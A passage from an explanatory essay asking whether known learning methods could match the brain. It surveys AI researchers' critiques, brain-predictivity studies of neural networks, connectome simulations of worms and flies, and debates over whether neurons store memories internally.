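LeCun thinks the missing piece is a model of the physical world. He argues that predicting every word or pixel wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. His alternative predicts a compressed description of what will happen next. In 2025 his team at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 this way on more than a million hours of video, followed by 62 hours of robot recordings. The model then controlled robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories, where it picked up new objects and put them down elsewhere in 65 to 80% of attempts.

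Sutton gave a different diagnosis to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He said that language models imitate what people say but have no goal in the world, so they cannot find out whether they were right. He wants systems that learn continually from the results of their own actions, as animals do, and said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to human intelligence. The criticism applies best to pretraining, since reinforcement learning on mathematics or games gives a model goals and results.

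Marcus argues that networks need built-in machinery for manipulating symbols and explicit models of the world. Astra's invented shorthand partly supports him, because symbols evidently helped it play. But no programmer wrote the shorthand, which counts against building symbols in.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 image network and later co-founded OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours, and a person to a student who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has a better career. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and walk so efficiently, but it is a less convincing explanation for programming or mathematics, which are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever concluded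 that people may have a better way of learning.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects much less to be missing. In his 2024 Nobel lecture he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He reasons that natural things have survived some process of selection, as mountains survive erosion and animals survive competition, and that this gives them structure a learning algorithm can exploit. If he is right, human behaviour is the sort of data that Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia theorem relies on. The conjecture remains unproven, though successes with proteins and Go are encouraging. In late 2025 Hassabis said that scaling up current systems might be enough for human-level AI, but he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary.

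Hinton goes further and suspects that backpropagation may be better than the brain's method. He argued in 2023 that a large language model stores thousands of times more knowledge than any person has, but in about a trillion connections, while a brain has about 100 trillion. A human life lasts roughly two billion seconds, so a brain has about 50,000 connections for each second of experience. On his account, brains use a huge number of connections to learn from very little experience, while machines use fewer connections and learn from far more data. This is another possible explanation for what Sutskever noticed, because larger networks tend to need fewer examples to reach a given score.

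None of these critics thinks that cognition requires something no computer could do. LeCun and Sutton want different training, and Marcus wants different starting equipment. The sufficiency claim is compatible with both. Only Sutskever's complaint suggests a principle that perhaps nobody has formulated yet. Both of Patel's interviews took place before the 2026 results. Astra's efficient play makes it harder to say that models cannot adapt to a new task, but it doesn't show how much practice went into making Astra.

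### Missing principles and unfinished methods

A machine may lack an ability because a principle is missing or because nobody has finished developing a known method. AI has had both kinds of failure. A real missing principle held back the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's learning machine of 1960. Brooks recounts how Minsky and Papert's 1969 book about its limits effectively killed research on neural networks for many years. A single artificial neuron outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. To answer "is exactly one of these inputs on?", it would need

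$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

The second and third conditions imply that $w_1 + w_2$ is greater than $2t$, and since $t$ is not negative, this contradicts the last. No amount of data or computing power would have helped. The machine needed a middle layer and a way to train it. The missing principle turned out to be backpropagation, which came later and is another learning rule that runs on an ordinary computer.

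In 2012 Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed a test of common sense in language. It uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the machine has to say what is too big. The researchers expected that word statistics would not be enough and that a machine would have to reason about the situation. By 2019 a language model with some extra training on similar sentences got about 90% right without any separate mechanism for reasoning.

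The contrast suggests checking whether performance keeps rising with more data, larger networks and more computing power. Performance does keep rising for robots in homes, so that method doesn't seem to have reached its limit. In Dohare and colleagues' experiment, further training made the networks worse at learning. Fixing this required only a small change of method, at least in networks far smaller than a language model. Sutskever's complaint is the hardest to resolve, because even an inefficient learner can improve steadily with enough data. Answering him would take a machine that learns a new skill, such as driving, from about as much practice as a person needs.

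## Do trained networks work like brains on the inside?

Besides comparing benchmark scores, researchers can give a network and a brain the same pictures or sentences and compare the activity inside them. A network that went through the same steps as the brain would be a mechanism match, and would show that known methods can produce the brain's own solution. The most common measure is *brain predictivity*, which is how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same inputs.

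### How to measure brain predictivity

Much of this work concerns the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Researchers show a monkey thousands of pictures while electrodes record from a hundred or more sites in its IT. They run the same pictures through a network and store the activity of every unit in one layer. For each recording site they then do the following:

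1. Set aside a fifth of the pictures.
2. With the other four fifths, find the weighted sum of unit activities that comes closest to the site's responses.
3. Use that weighted sum to predict the responses to the pictures set aside, and correlate the predictions with the actual responses.
4. Repeat with a different fifth until every picture has had its turn.
5. Correct the correlation for the unreliability of the recordings.

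Step 2 usually includes a penalty for large weights, because a weighted sum of the layer's thousands of units could otherwise fit the noise. A weighted sum can't do much computing, so if it predicts the activity of a neuron that responds to faces, the layer must already contain something that separates faces from other things.

Step 5 is necessary because a neuron never responds to a picture in exactly the same way twice. Researchers show each picture many times, split the repetitions into two halves, and check how well the halves agree. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, calculate the percentage of variance explained as

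$$100 \times \left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_m\,\rho_n}}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation from step 3 and $\rho_m$ and $\rho_n$ are the reliabilities of the model and the neuron. A network that always gives the same output has a reliability of 1. If $r$ is 0.6 and the neuron's reliability is 0.81, the corrected correlation is 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67, and the model explains 44% of the variance instead of 36%. The correction can be large. For the two monkeys in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), even a perfect model could typically reach a correlation of only 0.71 in one and 0.83 in the other.

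### Networks that nobody fitted to a brain

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) reported the founding result for vision in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They compared many layered networks and found that the better a network was at sorting objects into categories, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT). Their best network matched people on a range of recognition tasks. Its last layer explained about half of the variance in IT responses that was not noise, and its middle layers predicted responses in V4, an earlier visual area.

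This impressed people because nobody had used brain recordings to train the network. It had learned only to recognise objects, yet it developed stages that resembled the brain's, in the same order. The natural explanation was that the task has few good solutions and that evolution and backpropagation had produced similar ones.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, reported something similar for 43 language models and brain recordings of people reading or listening. GPT-2 predicted the recordings best, coming close to the limit set by noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the brain better, so the team concluded that prediction shapes how people understand language. But they also found that a model's architecture contributed substantially to the fit, so training did not account for all of it.

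Researchers could then compete on how well their networks predicted brain activity. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks. Its neural scores use recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, made while monkeys viewed 2,560 pictures for a tenth of a second each.

### What a good fit can hide

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) found that networks of quite different designs all predicted human IT well, though trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (2023), St-Yves, Allen and colleagues trained networks directly on scans of four human visual areas. A network with a single chain of layers learned a hierarchy like the one Yamins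 and colleagues had found, but a network with a separate branch for each area predicted the scans accurately without learning one. The match between the order of layers and the order of brain areas is therefore weaker evidence that networks work like brains than it first seemed.

Language models that have never processed a picture can predict activity in human visual cortex, and some researchers took this as a sign that language shapes human vision. Macaques are an especially good check on that interpretation because they have no language. *Monkey See, Model Knew* applied the same procedure to four people and six macaques who had seen the same 1,000 captioned photographs, and the pattern of results was markedly similar in both species.

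There are similar doubts about the language results. *Far from the Shallow* (2025) attributes most of ordinary language models' success in predicting brain activity to shallow features of the text. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth, in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer another explanation of the link with next-word prediction. Learning to guess the next word produces features useful for many language tasks, and such features would help predict activity in a brain that understands language, whether or not it constantly guesses the next word.

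A model can also predict neurons well and be useless for controlling them. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* explains why. For example, suppose a neuron responds only to the first of two features, and that across natural photographs the first varies by about 1 and the second by only 0.01. If the fitted model wrongly gives the second feature a weight of 5, its predictions are off by about 0.05, which is too small to notice. But someone using the model to design a picture to excite the neuron will mostly change the second feature, and the neuron won't respond.

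*Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?* goes further and argues that linear regression favours certain kinds of model regardless of how the brain works. If so, researchers who choose networks by their regression scores would learn mainly about regression.

That criticism is harder to apply to a test of how brains change. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) compared monkeys and a network that learned to identify the same objects in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*. According to MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain*, the network's internal changes closely paralleled those in the monkeys' brains. The brain may still use a different learning rule. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues suspect it does, because the order and location of backpropagation's error signals don't match the brain's.

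### Predicting the network from the brain

If a network represents objects as the brain does, the brain's activity should also predict the network's. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto tested this in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. To make the test fair, they used a second monkey as the standard, because even two brains differ. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) mentions that the number of neurons in the human neocortex can vary by up to a factor of two between people, so their neurons can't be paired one to one.

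York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a main set of 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, chairs and planes, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 pictures showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) reports that good networks explained about 50% of the variance in IT neurons, but many of the networks' own units could not be predicted from IT neurons. Between monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. The asymmetry could arise if, for example, a layer had one unit for an object's shape, one for its size and one for the texture of the background, while the neurons responded only to mixtures of shape and size. The layer would then predict every neuron perfectly, but no combination of neurons would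 predict the texture unit.

Muzellec and Kar call the predictable units "common" and the others "unique". In a related conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), they found that the units IT predicted best were better than the worst-predicted ones at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. The unique units may therefore be part of a different method of recognising objects.

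Electrodes sample only a tiny part of IT, so unrecorded neurons might carry some of what the unique units represent. The comparison between monkeys only partly addresses this. A small sample is enough to predict neurons in another monkey's brain, but predicting a network layer whose activity varies in many more independent ways might require a larger sample.

Kostousov and colleagues found evidence that this variety matters. They trained a network to recognise when two altered pictures came from the same photograph, and added a penalty that concentrated its activity into fewer independent patterns. The variance in the network's units that IT could explain rose from 12% to 29%. To combine the two directions, they used

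$$\frac{2FR}{F + R}$$

where $F$ is the percentage explained in the neurons and $R$ the percentage explained in the network. This measure rose from about 20% to 31%. The two directions became more equal mainly because IT predicted the network better, although the network also became modestly worse at predicting IT.

The results also depend on what the monkey is doing. In most experiments it only looks at pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with two monkeys that either looked passively or had to tell objects apart. Since the networks had learned to recognise objects, the researchers expected a closer match during the task, but they found a weaker one.

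### Human-like parts that do little of the work

All of these studies compare activity, which doesn't show whether a network's performance depends on its brain-like parts. Researchers can test this in a network by removing those parts.

In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) gave 25 people 400 puzzles while recording their eye movements and their EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. In each puzzle, a person saw seven symbols in a pattern, such as AAABAAA, and had to supply the eighth, here B. The researchers also gave eight language models a version in words. People got 82% right, and the three largest models got between 75% and 82%.

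To compare people with models, the team measured how much the brain's responses differed between each pair of the eight patterns, which gives 28 differences. They did the same for a layer of each model and correlated the two lists. The correlations averaged 0.21, which the team took as preliminary evidence of shared principles. But with only 28 pairs, a correlation of that size would turn up by chance about one time in six.

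In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) then examined individual *attention heads* in 17 models. An attention head is a small part of a language model that selects earlier words and passes information from them to the word the model is processing. The team scored each head for its similarity to the human EEG. To measure how much each head contributed to the answer, they scrambled a puzzle, inserted the head's output from an intact one, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

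The two scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017. The team also removed heads in order of various scores and compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number at random.

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contribute most to the right answer | 42.6 | 12.5% |
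| Those that represent the pattern in the same way across languages and formats | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Those most similar to human EEG | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Those that attend to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Those that attend to the odd one out | 0.3 or less | at every point tested |

Removing the EEG-like heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so the EEG-like heads contributed to performance, but far less than the heads used to solve the puzzle.

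In all 17 models, the heads that attended to the odd one out focused on roughly the symbols that people looked at, but removing these heads usually did less damage than removing random ones. In five of the eight patterns, the odd symbol is also the answer, so it isn't clear why people look at it.

The study used only EEG, averaged over 17 electrodes at the front of the scalp while people moved their eyes freely. The signal therefore reflects looking as well as reasoning, and another signal might pick out different attention heads. Other heads may also compensate for those removed, which would hide the importance of the missing ones. Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva reported in 2026 that deliberately training models to predict brain activity poorly also made them worse at language tasks. Brain-like representations may therefore matter for a model as a whole, even though similarity to EEG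 is a poor guide to which heads solve a particular puzzle.

### Grid cells that depend on the target

Some trained networks seem to develop units that act like a particular kind of brain cell. Grid cells, which May-Britt and Edvard Moser's team discovered in rats in 2005, fire when the animal is at any of the points on a regular triangular grid. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained a network to keep track of its position from its speed and turns. Its output had to match simulated *place cells*, each of which fires around one location, and simulated cells that signal the direction of the head. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like activity, and an artificial agent given these units learned to take shortcuts. This suggested that grids are a good solution to navigation that both evolution and gradient descent had found.

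Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in 2022, after training more than 11,000 networks to track position. Nearly 90% of the networks learned to do it, but only about 10% of those developed grid-like units, even counting networks with just one such unit. Whether grids appeared depended mainly on the output the researchers trained the networks to produce. Networks trained to output plain coordinates did not develop grids. Grids appeared when the output was the activity of simulated place cells, each with a ring of suppressed activity of the right width around its preferred location. Schaeffer and his colleagues argued that real place cells have no such ring.

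There is a mathematical reason for this. Three sets of parallel stripes with the same spacing, at 60 degrees to one another, add up to a triangular grid:

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \cos(\mathbf{k}_1 \cdot \mathbf{x}) + \cos(\mathbf{k}_2 \cdot \mathbf{x}) + \cos(\mathbf{k}_3 \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the position, and each $\mathbf{k}$ gives the direction and spacing of one set of stripes. Place cells with a ring of the right width make stripes of one spacing especially useful, so the network combines them. Ben Sorscher and colleagues had already worked out much of this theory. They replied that the theory predicts when grids should and shouldn't appear, so a search through thousands of settings was bound to find many failures.

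That is a fair defence of the theory, but it still means that tracking position does not lead to grid cells without further assumptions. Most of Schaeffer's networks tracked position without grid cells, so the task does not require them, at least in the simple form the networks were given. A brain may have them because of some other constraint, such as the need to correct errors or to use the same cells in many environments.

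### Centaur and the missing instructions

*Centaur* is a language model that predicts people's decisions in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues described it in *Nature* in July 2025. They turned 160 experiments into text, covering more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices about gambling, memory, learning and other topics. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, to predict each choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total.

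For people whose data it had not seen, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice they made. Llama without the extra training assigned 56%, and cognitive models that psychologists had written for the specific experiments assigned 57%. Centaur also predicted choices well when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a familiar task, added a third option to a two-option gamble, or tested it on logical reasoning, which was not in its training data. Its internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, although its training included no brain data.

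Critics questioned whether Centaur was simulating the tasks at all. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer with the same letter. A person would have followed the new order. Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the specialised cognitive models did. It generally did best with the original instructions, though, so it was making some use of them.

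It probably relied on the earlier choices in the text. Someone who has pressed the left button in nine of the last ten rounds will probably press it again, and predicting this doesn't require knowing the rules. Sarah Schröder and colleagues found a related weakness in Centaur and other language models. When they slightly reworded moral scenarios so that the meaning changed, people's ratings shifted much more than the models'.

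Centaur predicts human behaviour impressively well in familiar kinds of experiment, but it is poor evidence about how people arrive at that behaviour. Its memory for digits shows that its short-term memory does not work by the same mechanism as people's.

### What a match or mismatch would mean

The similarities support part of the sufficiency claim. A network that learned only to recognise objects can explain about half of the variance in IT, so ordinary learning can produce many of the distinctions that those neurons make, without any unknown mechanism. The other half might equally reflect a missing mechanism, different training pictures, the network's lack of a body that needs food, or a different architecture, and we can't tell which from the score.

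The claim requires only that machines match the brain's performance, so an internal difference would count against it only if the difference explained something machines still do badly and no known method could make up for it. Researchers could look for such a difference by training networks with fewer unique units and testing whether they learn from fewer pictures or are better at recognizing chairs lying on their backs. An improvement would mean that the brain's way of seeing has an advantage, but also that an ordinary training method can reproduce it.

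Predicting brain activity will never be enough to show that a network works by the same mechanism as the brain. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that prediction alone can't replace causal explanation, which requires researchers to measure a system's parts and interfere with them. For example, they could silence a group of neurons in a monkey and the corresponding units in a network, then check whether both make the same mistakes. If the mistakes matched for many different groups, it would be much harder to explain the similarity as a product of regression.

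## What does the brain contain that the models leave out?

Real neurons do more than the units of artificial networks. Their branches process signals on the way to the cell body, some of the chemicals they release drift past the synapses to other cells, and neurons may store memories internally. If cognition depends on one of these processes, models that omit it might lack a principle, or only a detail that engineers could add with existing methods.

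### How complicated is one neuron?

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. Nobody can record every input to a living neuron, so they used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, with its full tree of dendrites. They sent random signals to its synapses and recorded when it fired. Then they trained networks by backpropagation to predict, from the same signals, whether the neuron would fire in a given millisecond.

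| Simulated neuron | Network that imitated it well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neuron that sums its inputs | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Cortical neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Complete cortical neuron | 7 layers of 128 units | 0.991 |

The score is the chance that the network rates a millisecond in which the neuron fired higher than one in which it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The version published in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers.

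NMDA receptors make such a difference because they pass current only when a chemical signal has arrived and the voltage of the surrounding membrane is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether nearby synapses are active. On a single branch with nine such synapses, the response also depends on whether the signals arrive in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body or the other way. A network with four hidden units reproduced this sensitivity to order, which a unit that only adds up its inputs can't do.

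Human neurons may be even more complicated. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes dendrites that respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. The Perceptron couldn't do this until engineers added a middle layer, so a single human neuron may contain the equivalent of that layer.

In *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, St Jules (2021) took the result to mean that people probably underestimate the computing power of animal brains. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had calculated in 2020 that running a network of this kind for every neuron would put the brain at about $10^{21}$ operations a second, a million times the common estimate of $10^{15}$. At that rate, growing up would take $10^{30}$ operations, 2,000 times as many as the largest training run used.

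That figure is almost certainly too high. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that a much smaller network might do just as well if training could find it. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues found a model that needed fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had needed millions. At two operations per number and a thousand steps a second, this comes to

$$10^{11} \times 10^4 \times 2 \times 10^3 = 2 \times 10^{18}$$

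operations a second for the whole brain. Complicated neurons also don't give a brain more to learn with. In the imitation, only the weights on the input synapses would change with experience, because the hidden layers stand for fixed properties of the dendrites.

An ordinary network learned by backpropagation to reproduce what dendrites do, so known methods seem able to capture them. But the network imitated a simulation, so we can't use it to learn about anything the simulation left out.

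### Signals that bypass the worm's wiring

In 1986 John White and colleagues published the *connectome* of the worm *C. elegans*, a map of its 302 neurons and the synapses between them. Researchers still cannot predict from this map alone what happens in the worm when one neuron becomes active, which suggests that wiring is not all that matters.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) engineered worms whose neurons respond to a focused beam of light and glow when active. In 113 animals, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. By strict statistical criteria, 6% of these pairs had a reliable connection, direct or indirect.

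They then simulated the same experiment with a model based on the connectome. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger real one, but over all pairs the model's predictions of response size were worse than guessing the average every time. Some neurons responded strongly although the model predicted almost nothing, and many directly wired pairs showed no response. The researchers next fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding new ones. The fit improved but was still poor.

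Part of the explanation is *neuropeptides*, small protein-like molecules that a neuron can release away from its synapses and that act on any cell with a matching receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak connections, yet stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would stay silent. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. In mutant worms that can't release peptides normally, these neurons responded weakly or not at all. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, about as fast as the other pairs do.

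Biologists had usually thought of peptides as slowly adjusting how excitable neurons are, so their speed was a surprise. But modelling them does not seem to require a new principle, because a modeller can treat them as a second wiring diagram, with a connection wherever one neuron makes a peptide and another has its receptor. Gene-expression data already make this partly possible. In an earlier peptide network predicted from such data, a neuron type called AVD was among the 25 best connected, and AVD appeared often among the 53 pairs.

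Peptides can't be the whole explanation, because the wiring model also fitted the mutants poorly, though better than it fitted worms without the mutation. Some of the mismatch may be due to wrong assumptions in the model about timing, or to the condition of the worms. They were held still, and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible had already reduced their crawling speed by at least 80%. It is also unclear how much fast peptide signalling matters in a human brain, where the molecules would have to drift much further.

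### What the fly's wiring predicts

The fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and its connectome has been far more useful for prediction. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 of these neurons, with 50 million synaptic connections, using one of the simplest equations for a neuron that fires:

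$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{rest})}{T} \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, which leaks back towards its resting value $V_{rest}$ of −52 millivolts with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds. The neuron fires when $v$ reaches −45 millivolts. The input $g$ fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. When a connected neuron fires, it adds 0.275 millivolts to $g$ for each synapse between them, or subtracts that amount if it is inhibitory. Because of the leak, an incoming spike raises the voltage by at most 16% of what it adds to $g$, so a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses.

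The 0.275 was the only number the team chose freely. The wiring came from the connectome, and the other values came from earlier studies. A program had predicted which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether the neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

When the team activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, four also made the fly extend it. The model was right about 95% of the types, but always predicting no effect would have been right for 87%. Of all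 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were right, or 84% without this experiment.

The most convincing results are the unexpected ones. Researchers had thought a little-understood group of taste neurons attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, except when the sugar was very strong, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model also got a cell type called Usnea wrong. When the team blocked a gene that neurons need to make peptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent, so the wiring diagram probably leaves out a chemical signal here too. The model also handles inhibition badly, because its neurons fire only when something drives them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect.

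In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined a connectome with learning. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, all from the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The connectome doesn't show how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or how strong one synapse is. This left 734 unknown numbers. The team set them by training the network with backpropagation to estimate motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

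They trained 50 such networks and compared the ten best with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether a neuron prefers light or dark for all 32 types where biologists knew the answer. They also identified the two families of neuron that respond to motion in particular directions. The networks made some mistakes, such as activating a neuron in response to a flash that should have inhibited it.

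With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the network got the neurons' preferences for light and dark right, but did badly on direction. Training without the detailed wiring also predicted neural activity poorly. Combining the real wiring with training did not always reproduce the fly's solution. One type of neuron responds to upward motion in real flies, but in some of the 50 networks it responded to downward motion, and in others to no particular direction. The networks that matched the fly were slightly better at the task on average.

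Both fly models leave out peptides, most of the complexity of dendrites and any change with experience, yet they still predict a good deal. This conflicts with the worm results less than it may seem to, because the worm study involved predicting the size of the response in every pair of neurons in the head, while the fly studies focused mainly on a few well-understood circuits, where a yes-or-no answer was often enough.

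### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

Several groups have since put simulated flies in simulated bodies, and some of the publicity greatly exaggerated the science. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one from 2025 that walks and flies realistically. Its controller is an ordinary artificial network trained to copy the movements of real flies, so it is not a model of the fly's brain.

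In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to some food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a body. Eon's chief executive called it "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

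Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The virtual fly's brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, and Lappalainen and colleagues' network supplies its vision. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual world to the simulated sensory neurons, reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, and turns it into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster". A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, and it calls the visual signals somewhat "decorative" because they hardly influence what the virtual fly does. The model also has almost no learning, hunger or other internal states.

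Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The model walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. Brunton told The Transmitter, in *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, that researchers need to be very careful when interpreting such work.

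One reviewer asked for a comparison with shuffled or random wiring. Brunton's team had asserted that random wiring would work equally well but had not tried it. Another reviewer noted that worms crawl by rhythmic movements, so their wiring might supply a rhythm useful for walking. Either way, the sphinx shows that realistic walking is poor evidence for a realistic brain if a trained network links the brain to the body. It doesn't undermine the predictions about feeding and grooming that Shiu and colleagues had already tested in living flies.

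Better versions of Eon's model are now possible. The model has no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, but Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports a connectome of the entire nervous system, with around 160,000 neurons. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained a controller with the connections of the fly's brain. A harder test than walking would be whether a simulated brain reproduces activity it wasn't trained to produce. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests looking for the bump of activity that tracks a real fly's direction by moving around a ring of neurons as the fly turns.

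### A cell that learns to wait

Even a perfect connectome would miss any memories that neurons store inside themselves. The best evidence for such memories comes from Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. If an animal repeatedly hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on its eye, it learns to blink just before the puff. The Purkinje cells involved learn to stop firing at the right moment, which releases the blink.

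In the standard explanation, the tone sets off activity in many input fibres, some active after 100 milliseconds, others after 200, and so on. The cell doesn't measure time itself; it only has to weaken the synapses of the fibres that are active at the right moment.

Fredrik Johansson and colleagues at Lund University tested this in ferrets in 2014. They replaced the tone with direct electrical stimulation of the input fibres, so the fibres no longer carried a pattern that could mark the time. A second stimulus, in place of the puff, followed after a fixed delay of 150 to 300 milliseconds. The cells still learned to pause, with timing that matched the delay. Blocking the neighbouring inhibitory neurons with a drug did not remove the pause. The team concluded that the timing mechanism is inside the Purkinje cell.

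Changes in synaptic strength alone can't easily explain this, because a stronger or weaker synapse makes a response larger or smaller but doesn't delay it. Most of the evidence comes from one laboratory, though, and electrical stimulation might also affect other cells that contribute to the timing. In 2020 Daniel Majoral and colleagues proposed a biochemical model of how proteins inside the cell could store the interval.

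If Johansson is right, most artificial networks lack something that real neurons have. But engineers could easily give every unit an adjustable delay and train it along with the weights. Lappalainen and colleagues did something similar when they trained the response times of their model's neurons.

### Can synapses store numbers?

The psychologist Randy Gallistel draws a much broader conclusion from such findings. He thinks neuroscientists are looking for memory in the wrong place.

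1. Animals store quantities and calculate with them. A desert ant that has wandered about in search of food can run straight home, so it must keep track of distances and directions.
2. On the usual theory, experience gradually strengthens or weakens a synapse.
3. The resulting strength mixes several facts together, so nobody could recover the original quantities from it.
4. So the brain must store quantities in something else, most likely molecules inside neurons.

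As an example of step 3, suppose that each reward closes half the gap between a synapse's strength and its maximum of 1. Two rewards raise the strength from 0 to 0.75, and so does a single larger reward that closes three quarters of the gap. Someone who reads the value 0.75 can't tell which happened.

But step 4 doesn't follow, because a group of synapses can store information that a single synapse cannot. In the standard account of the blink, the stored interval depends on *which* synapses have changed. If the only weakened synapse belongs to the fibre that is active after 300 milliseconds, the cell has stored the number 300. Artificial networks show that this works on a large scale. Training changes only a language model's weights, yet the model can output the fact that the Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. The networks in the grid-cell experiments also tracked their position, as the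 ant does, using only weights and activity.

Gallistel could still be right about animals, since evolution may not have found the same method that works in a machine. He can cite a 2015 experiment in which Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues gave mice a drug that prevents synapses from strengthening after a frightening experience. The mice seemed to have forgotten the experience, but they froze in fear when the researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during it. The memory had survived without the stronger synapses. However, the researchers attributed its survival to the pattern of connections between those neurons, not to molecules inside them.

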